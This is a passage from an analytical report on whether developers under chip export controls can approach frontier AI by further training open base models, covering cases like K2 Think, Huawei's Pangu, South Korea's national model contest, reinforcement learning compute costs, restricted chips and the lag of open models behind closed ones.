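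Nemotron-Cascade 2 shows how much a good recipe can add to a small base. It isn't an example of a developer short of chips catching up, because Nvidia has plenty of chips and pretrained the base itself. Nvidia published the weights and training data, so others can copy much of the recipe.

### K2 Think

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think in September 2025. The model is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Killian, Li and Sun (2025) built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. They fine-tuned it on long reasoning, added reinforcement learning, and used extra compute at answer time. Their paper, *K2-Think*, claims that the model matched or surpassed GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, both much larger.

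Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab disputed K2 Think's claim to be near the best open models. They found test problems in the training data, and objected that K2 Think could choose among several attempts, with help from another model, while its rivals answered once. Both problems inflate the apparent value of the training. The second matters less to a user who is happy to pay for several attempts, but a fair comparison would give the rivals the same help. The claim is therefore unreliable, although the 2025 replications showed that further training can make Qwen2.5-32B a much better reasoner.

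MBZUAI then replaced the borrowed base with its own. *K2 Think V2* describes a successor built on K2-V2, which the university had released in December 2025. The team also removed training problems that overlapped with important tests. Building on Qwen gave MBZUAI a reasoning model some months before it had a suitable base of its own, and the team expanded its reinforcement learning dataset and reused it for the second version.

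### Chinese use of Llama, and the Pangu dispute

Many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama, but some borrowed less than it seemed. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models but trained the weights itself, which saved design work but meant it still had to pay for pretraining.

The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 13B for intelligence work, using about 100,000 military dialogues. That is very little training, and the model was already small and old. Meta's terms prohibited military use, so the case shows that an open model can reach users its developer meant to exclude, but ChatBIT was nowhere near the frontier.

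Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE would be a more interesting case if the allegation about it were true. American controls cut Huawei off from Nvidia's advanced chips, so it trains on its own Ascend chips. Days after Huawei published the model in mid-2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, that is, reused the dense model's trained weights to build a mixture of experts.

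The test compares the weights in models' attention layers, which control how a model relates tokens to each other. For each of the four main attention matrices in a layer, it measures how widely the weights are spread, using the standard deviation. This gives four curves running from the model's first layer to its last, whose shapes can be compared with those of other models. The average correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves of a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen still resembled those of its parent.

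Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost (2025) reports that HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. The notice is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights, because a developer can train its own model with reused code. Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

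The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it isn't conclusive. Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that HonestAGI's analysis went offline and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, later alleged further training on rivals' models, but nobody has confirmed the allegations. DIGITIMES mentions the posts in its report on the lab director's resignation in 2026.

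Even if Huawei started from Qwen, it may not have saved much compute. Huawei said it trained Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, not far below the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. A developer able to do that much training on its own chips could have pretrained a comparable model from scratch. Pangu Pro MoE, a mid-sized model with 72 billion parameters, was also well behind the best models of 2025.

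### South Korea's rule against borrowed weights

Many governments want a national model, but few can pay for one on the scale of OpenAI's. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, and Japan's Swallow project further pretrains models such as Llama on Japanese text. Both projects mainly aim to improve performance in local languages, and building on an open base model works well for that.

South Korea set a stricter goal in 2025, when it began a contest to develop models that could rival those of the United States and China. Contestants received subsidised chips and data and faced an elimination round roughly every six months. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget at about $350 million. According to Digital Today, the science ministry defined an independent model as one whose Korean developer had done everything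 from the design to the pretraining, which ruled out fine-tuned foreign models.

In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry used that definition to disqualify Naver, the country's largest internet company, even though its benchmark scores were good enough to advance. Naver's model included a Qwen encoder, a component that converts images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Asia Business Daily reports that contestants could use foreign architectures and open-source code but had to reset any borrowed weights and retrain them on their own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and could swap it in.

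Kan and colleagues say the government settled the details only after the teams had submitted their models, which seems unfair to Naver. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, made a more basic objection, telling Digital Today that what matters is whether a country has the right and the ability to modify and run a model independently. On that view, an open model with a suitable licence is enough. The ministry regards reuse as access to a capable model, not as a national capability. Its rule tests whether Korean teams can train a model themselves, an ability they would need if foreign developers stopped publishing weights.

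The contest also produced the best evidence that a small developer may not need a borrowed base. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, replaced one of the eliminated teams. The table compares Motif's model with the other three in the second round. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) gives the sizes, and *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) gives the scores.

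| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 |

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026). Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million in total, and that Motif had 768 B200 chips.

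By a rough calculation, training a model with 13 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic token count, takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25 per cent utilisation, 768 B200s could do that in six weeks. The 368 chips available to Thomson Reuters would need about three months, compared with the 18 months estimated earlier for a base like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. So a firm of that size could pretrain a respectable model if it kept the number of active parameters low and had a team that knew how.

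Motif was still the team eliminated in August. It came last in both the expert review and user testing, so its benchmark scores may exaggerate how useful the model is. Kan and colleagues think the judging favoured large companies, and note that users knew whose model they were testing. The gap between the best and worst teams was small, at 2.4 points out of 35 in the expert review and 5 out of 25 in user testing.

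LG stayed in the contest and released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November. Eight weeks of further training raised its performance by 70 per cent, according to *LG AI연구원, ‘K-엑사원 2.5’ 무료로 푼다...8주 추가 학습에 성능 70%↑* (전, 2026). If that figure refers to the same index, the score would have risen from 31 to about 53. LG started from its own weights, so this fits the contest's rules, but further training is the same technique used by the projects that build on Qwen or GLM.

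### Whether a chip-restricted developer has come close

None of the cases combines a borrowed base, a developer under export controls and a near-frontier result:

| Model | Borrowed base | Compute added | Distance from the frontier | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1.3 to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Probably six months or more in general | Money |
| K2 Think | Qwen2.5-32B | Unclear | Behind the leaders; exact position disputed | Unclear |
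| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | None (Nvidia's own) | Unclear | Close in maths and programming contests, far behind as an agent | None |
| ChatBIT | Llama 2 13B | Very little | Very far | Export controls |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B alleged, Huawei denies it | 13 trillion tokens of training | Well behind | Export controls |
| Motif 3 | None | About $15 million for the whole project | Tenth worldwide | Money |

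The strongest results in 2026 from building on open base models built by others still come from Cursor and Thomson Reuters, each in its own field, and both companies could buy Nvidia's newest chips.

No chip-restricted developer has announced a model built on an open base that generally matches the frontier. This is mild evidence against the view that reusing open bases removes most of the barrier. Strong open bases have been free to download since at least early 2025, and unrestricted firms needed only months to build good products on them. If further training took few chips and led to general parity with the frontier, some restricted developer would probably have announced such a model by now.

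The gap in the record is only mild evidence, because the developers best placed to try, DeepSeek and Moonshot, can pretrain their own bases and would gain little from borrowing one. Firms with far fewer chips would gain much more, but most of them want a working product and may never publish test scores. The gap also doesn't show that export controls prevented such projects. Prime Intellect needed only 512 chips, so a restricted developer might manage a project of that size with older hardware.

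Some developers may also build on open models without saying so. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face don't state what they were built on. Writer, an American company, sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has named no base model for it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the probabilities that models give to one-token answers, and found Palmyra X5 as close to an open Qwen3 model as two samples from the same model usually are. *Forty Questions* (2026) found the same match with a different set of questions, but cautions that similar answers don't prove that one model came from the other. Writer did name GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra X5's successor, Palmyra x6.

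Two strong Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-2.6-1T, also answered much like Qwen in the one-token test. They may have reused Qwen's weights, or they may have been trained on Qwen's outputs or on similar data. Reuse would make them important cases, because both companies are subject to the chip controls on China. Ling has a trillion parameters, far more than any of the Qwen models discussed here, so it can't just be a fine-tuned version of one. The test can also miss real reuse. Nvidia openly built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but after heavy post-training its answers were closer to Qwen's.

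Comparing models' weights is more reliable. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its benchmark and flagged none of the unrelated ones as derived. But the tool needs access to the weights, so a developer can avoid the check by offering its model only as an online service. It also can't detect distillation. Undisclosed reuse by a chip-restricted developer is therefore most likely to go unnoticed in closed products.

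## How much compute post-training takes and whether weaker or scattered chips can supply it

An open base model saves a developer only the compute for pretraining, so it helps less if the developer then needs a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. In early 2025, reinforcement learning added a few per cent to the compute used to pretrain a base model. By that summer, at least one leading laboratory seemed to be using as much compute for it as for pretraining. Developers short of good chips are helped by the fact that most of the chips in a reinforcement learning job generate text, which slower or scattered chips can do reasonably well. There is still little evidence that such chips can do this for a near-frontier model.

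### The growing share of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used about 101,000 H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute.

That share is measured in chip-hours, and the share of FLOP was probably much smaller. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the run took 8 FLOP × 37 billion active parameters × 53 billion tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.5 per cent of V3's pretraining. The chips would have been working at only 4 per cent of their peak speed.

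An earlier estimate was far higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 per cent of pretraining, by assuming that the model generated 2 trillion tokens. That is not possible with 16-bit arithmetic, because the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training could supply only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, even at full speed.

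OpenAI used about ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. In the same article, Epoch AI forecast that if such jumps continued, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs by about 2026. Reasoning compute would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

xAI may have reached that point within two months. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, describes a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that suggests xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Other companies were well behind. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Alibaba was spending about 5 per cent of Qwen's pretraining compute on post-training, and that Google had spent less than that on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

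| Model | Reinforcement learning or post-training, relative to pretraining | Part of the combined compute that a free base would cover, derived |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75%, in chip-hours | 96% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1%, estimated | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | under 5%, estimated | over 95% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100%, from xAI's chart | 50% |
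| Qwen (January 2026) | about 5%, estimated | 95% |

Llama-Nemotron needed so little reinforcement learning partly because Nvidia built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and first fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning.

The forecast was roughly right for xAI and too early for Google and Alibaba. Without figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, it is hard to check whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year. Post-training compute is clearly still rising elsewhere. The project described in *Beam Model Technical Report* generated more than 80 million attempts, about 15 times as many as R1-Zero's run. Cursor's own training, including continued pretraining, made up 85 per cent of the total compute for Composer 2.5, and the free base covered only the other 15 per cent.

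OpenAI's experience suggests that an ageing base model can stay useful if its owner keeps post-training it. According to Kourabi and Patel, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o's base, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. A developer that downloads a base may not be able to match this, because OpenAI had far more compute for post-training.

Training tasks add to the cost. Kourabi and Patel report that a working copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred would cost $4 million, several times the cost of the chips for INTELLECT-3. Coding tasks are much cheaper because developers can collect them from public software projects. One automated pipeline turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks, nearly as many as the 24,667 that DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2.

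### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent over 400,000 chip-hours on measuring how results improve with reinforcement learning compute. Their data fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C chip-hours, on problems held back from training.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
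- A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, its ceiling is 61 per cent, C_mid is 5,000 chip-hours and B is 1. Only the ceiling comes from the paper.

| Chip-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 60% |

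The first 20,000 hours add 25 points, and the next 80,000 add fewer than 5. A developer with a fifth of a rival's compute would score slightly lower on these problems if both used the same base model and method.

The training method can change the ceiling, A. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision. This change reduced a mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that learns from them, which give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Many other popular adjustments affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer with only enough compute for short tests could choose a worse method.

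But short runs can still help developers plan longer ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted its results at 100,000. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, got less consistent results with other models. Their predictions for maths were accurate up to about twice the compute used to fit them, while those for coding and planning tasks were noisier.

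Post-training a stronger base also takes less compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model in the Meta study matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A small developer could not have pretrained the larger model, so in this case an open base saves compute in both pretraining and post-training.

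Carefully prepared data can save even more on a narrow task. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions and writes reports. The agent matched the average score of an earlier one, DR Tulu, after 140 training steps instead of 1,900. The whole project cost about $1,700, compared with over $30,000 for DR Tulu, and its reinforcement learning took 750 hours of chip time on A100s, which date from 2020.

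### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord thinks reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to learn. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model can get from each token it processes:

1. In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token at every position. Since it can already guess much of the text, each token offers about 3 bits of new information.
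2. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model finds out only whether the whole answer succeeded. That is at most 1 bit.
3. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets that bit. Pretraining on as many tokens would have offered about 30,000 bits.
4. An agent working on a long task may write a million tokens for the same single bit, and the gap grows to about 3 million to one.

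One bit is the best case, reached only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1 per cent success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord notes that much of the information in web text is useless, while knowing whether an answer worked nearly always matters. Developers can also give partial credit for an answer. On-policy distillation avoids the problem of sparse feedback, because it compares the student model's probabilities with a teacher model's at every token of the student's answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used this method for V4, first training separate specialist models in areas such as maths, coding and agent work, then distilling them into one model.

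Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose but improves their other abilities less than pretraining does. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved in maths, but in other subjects one often improved while the other got worse. If Ord is right, a developer with an open base model and little compute has a much better chance of matching the leaders in one field than in general ability.

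He makes a separate argument about scaling. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that using 100 times as much compute at answer time raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Early increases still added little to the total because they started from almost nothing. But once a laboratory uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5.

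Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the slopes are based on only a few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. The recipe from the Meta study improved more than twice as fast as ordinary GRPO, though it was tested at a much smaller scale than o1.

Ord expects models to need ever more compute per use as their answers get longer. In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that new abilities start out expensive, but estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Small distilled models account for some of the fall, so benchmarks may overstate it.

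Epoch AI doesn't address the point about information per token in its reply. Both views of how much compute is needed are fairly encouraging for a follower. If Ord is right about diminishing returns, a developer that starts from a base with little reinforcement learning can still make gains that take little compute, while the leaders need much more compute for further gains. That advantage is smaller for a developer that starts from a finished open model, because the model's maker has already made many of the easier gains.

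### The best split between the stages

Shen and colleagues used their chess models to study how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They fitted one formula for how pretraining improves the model and another for how reinforcement learning builds on it, then compared 400 ways of dividing each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. With a small budget, the model first needs enough pretraining to solve some puzzles. As the budget grows, further pretraining improves the model less, so a larger share should go to reinforcement learning.

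These percentages are not a reliable guide to large language models. The biggest budget in the calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro and a millionth of the outside estimate for a leading closed model. The percentages also come from fitted curves, not from training every combination. Shen and colleagues checked the general pattern on a language model trained on maths, but that test didn't look for the best split. The percentages apply only to success on the first attempt.

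A developer that downloads its base faces a different decision, since someone else has already paid for pretraining. The ratio can still suggest how much post-training might be worthwhile. If 28 per cent were the right share for V4-Pro, reinforcement learning would take 0.28 / 0.72 = 39 per cent as much compute as pretraining, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $21 million, so few small developers could afford to make full use of the free base.

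### Why slower chips can generate attempts

Writing attempts and learning from them need different things from a chip. To write one token, a chip has to read all the active weights from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each. Arithmetic speed matters more for learning, because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export rules that limited arithmetic speed. It has about 15 per cent of the H800's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. The last three rows below are calculated for a dense 32-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic:

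| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, FLOP per second | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Tokens per second, one answer at a time | 105 | 125 |
| Share of peak arithmetic in use | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Answers at once before arithmetic becomes the limit | about 148 | about 18 |

The H20 writes a single answer faster than the H800. But chips normally write many answers at once, because they can read the model's weights once for all of them. The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 18 simultaneous answers, while the H800 reaches its limit at about 148. Very long answers reduce the H20's disadvantage, because each answer needs its own store of intermediate results, which the chip has to reread for every new token. These stores also take up memory, so even an H800 may not have room for 148 long answers.

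Large projects use most of their chips for generation. The project described in *Beam Model Technical Report* could use up to 8,576 chips to generate attempts and 1,920 to train on them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division on H200s, with a small group of machines for training and a larger one for generation.

Measured in FLOP, the balance is reversed, because learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small Qwen models with different splits of a fixed compute budget. With simple automatic checks, the runs with the highest training reward often used about 72 per cent of their FLOP for learning. When a second model graded the reasoning, that share fell to about 44 per cent, partly because the grader used some of the budget.

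A reinforcement learning job on H800s might use 82 per cent of its chip-hours for generation and 18 per cent for learning, as Beam's peak capacity would suggest. Learning takes 6.7 times as long on H20s. By a rough calculation, the whole job would need about twice as many chip-hours on H20s if generation runs at the same speed, and up to 6.7 times as many if arithmetic limits generation too. Pretraining would be near the upper figure, so the H20 is better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, especially if the developer has a few faster chips for the learning.

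### Spreading the work over distance

The machines that generate attempts don't need fast links to the machines that learn from them. They receive new weights from time to time and send back mostly text. Cursor used this to train Composer 2 with chips in three regions, including clusters in the United States and Europe that wrote attempts. The process went like this:

1. After each training step, the main cluster compared the new weights with the previous version.
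2. It compressed the differences and uploaded them to ordinary cloud storage.
3. Each remote cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new model.
4. The remote clusters switched to the new weights, even in the middle of an attempt, and kept writing.

Composer has about a trillion parameters, but one step of reinforcement learning changed them so little that the differences took up only "a handful of gigabytes". Sending the full model at 8 bits per parameter over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 2.3 hours, while sending 5 gigabytes of differences would take 40 seconds.

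Remote machines will sometimes use slightly outdated weights, but the method still works up to a point. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the machines training the model run up to eight steps ahead of the machines generating attempts.

Prime Intellect had tried a looser arrangement in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Contributors around the world used their own machines to generate the model's attempts at problems. Prime Intellect checked that they had run the right model and updated the weights centrally. At 16-bit precision the weights came to about 64 gigabytes, which would take about nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B at maths and coding, so the project was better evidence that the arrangement worked than that it could produce a leading model.

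Some post-training work needs no AI chips. Cursor used ordinary processors in four regions to run the coding sessions in which Composer practised, with hundreds of thousands of virtual computers per cluster. A developer could also spread the work by training specialist models like DeepSeek's on separate clusters and combining them later.

Scattering the work doesn't reduce the total amount, and both Cursor and Prime Intellect kept the learning on well-connected machines. Composer 2 is also weak evidence about whether older chips would suffice, because Cursor wrote its training software only for a recent generation of Nvidia chips.

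### Evidence from restricted chips

The clearest example of reinforcement learning entirely on H20s is a small robotics project described in *DRILL* (2026). It used 24 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 17,000 chip-hours, to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Some of that time went to pretraining a model that simulates the robot's surroundings. The project shows that a modest cluster of H20s can do reinforcement learning, but Beam had capacity for more than 400 times as many chips.

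H20s can also run much larger models. Sixteen can run Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so they could generate attempts for post-training a model of that size. Moonshot also has H20s and, according to its Kimi K3 model card, used them instead of the usual H100s for PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents post-train small models. This doesn't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3.

Pangu Pro MoE is the main example so far of a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. If Huawei's account of it is accurate, the chips can handle a long pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is harder to set up because the software that generates attempts and the software that learns from them must assign nearly the same probabilities to each token. Cursor had to record which experts each token used during generation and reuse those choices during learning, because small numerical differences could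 otherwise send a token to different experts. A developer that generated attempts on Ascend chips and learned from them on Nvidia chips would probably face larger mismatches, which might take months of engineering to fix.

DeepSeek's results suggest that limits on chips don't rule out competitive post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. But DeepSeek pretrained that model itself, so this isn't evidence about building on another developer's base model.

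It is therefore plausible that restricted chips suit the generation step of reinforcement learning, but doubtful that they suit the learning step. I expect a firm with a few hundred H20s could manage a project like INTELLECT-3 if it accepted a longer run. A project the size of Composer's would be much harder.

### Memory for the largest open models

Large open models also need a lot of memory, whatever the chip's speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its compressed weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, but the model runs on fewer:

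- AMD ran it on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each.
- Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 Nvidia H100s for $64 an hour. That was a spot price, which is cheaper because the provider can take the machines back.
- The 96-gigabyte version of the H20 would probably need 32 chips as well, since 16 have slightly less memory than the weights alone require.

Running one copy of K3 all year costs about $560,000 at Hyperstack's price. Storing its weights in 4 bits saves memory on older chips, but these chips lack the hardware to calculate with 4-bit weights directly, so they have to convert them first.

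Training takes far more memory than running. A common setup for adjusting every parameter keeps about 16 bytes for each one, to hold the weights, the changes to them and the optimiser's records. That gives a minimum number of chips with 80 gigabytes each:

| Model | Total parameters | Memory for full training, derived | Minimum number of chips, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 0.5 terabytes | 7 |
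| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 1.7 terabytes | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4.5 terabytes | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 26 terabytes | 320 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 45 terabytes | 560 |

Real training jobs need more chips than this because they also store intermediate results and generate attempts. Developers can reduce the memory needed by using leaner optimisers, or by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged, as Wilhelm and Kao did. Without these savings, a firm with a few hundred chips can't fully train Kimi K3, even though it can download the model, and would do better to start from one the size of V4-Flash.

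## Whether good open base models will keep coming

A developer that builds on someone else's model can improve only as fast as the maker releases new models, and only on the maker's terms. The supply is good in late 2026. The best open model is about three months behind the best public closed model, and Moonshot alone has released four versions of Kimi this year. The outlook is less certain, because some makers have tightened their licences or kept their best models closed, and pretraining at the leading laboratories may be improving much faster than before.

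### How far open models trail

The most careful estimates come from Epoch AI, which compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it relies on item response theory, a statistical method for comparing test-takers. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark like this:

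expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is the same for every benchmark.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent.
- s is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores at once. To take invented values, if D were 150 and s were 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50 per cent and one with a capability of 158 would score 69 per cent.

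In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the gap at four months and 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since it compares five months with almost three years. The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must actually score higher on the original results, the gap grows to six months.

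More recent estimates vary a lot with the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the ECI for cybersecurity.

| Open model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
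| Kimi K3, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ECI (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 93 days |

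scaling01 prefers the ECI because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index. These are also the tasks developers can most easily train for. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Epoch AI likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own estimate may be too low.

The gap also jumps whenever a leader releases a new model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model five ECI points behind on 1 September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored higher. That left K3, at about 155.5, more than ten points behind.

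These comparisons all leave out models that the closed laboratories haven't released. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 and predicted in July that Chinese models would reach that level between late December and March, roughly nine to eleven months after the announcement. K3.1 Pro may have reached it sooner. It equals Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure, and Fable 5.1 is above 161 on the ECI. But K3 looked weaker on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis indexes, and K3.1 Pro may too. Even if K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview on 4 November, that was seven months after the announcement, over three times the 64 days in the public comparison.

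The hidden gap matters most to governments that want to know who leads. The public gap of two to six months is more relevant to a firm choosing a model for its customers, because the firm competes with what those customers can buy.

### The extra delay for a developer that builds on them

A developer that reuses weights starts with the base's lag and falls further behind while it trains:

lag of the finished model = lag of the base at release + months until the new model is ready − months of frontier progress the added training is worth

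The middle term has usually been two to five months:

| Model | Its base came out | The finished model came out | Time between, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | July 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months |
| Composer 2 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Composer 2.5 | January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | February 2026 | July 2026 or later | 5 months or more |

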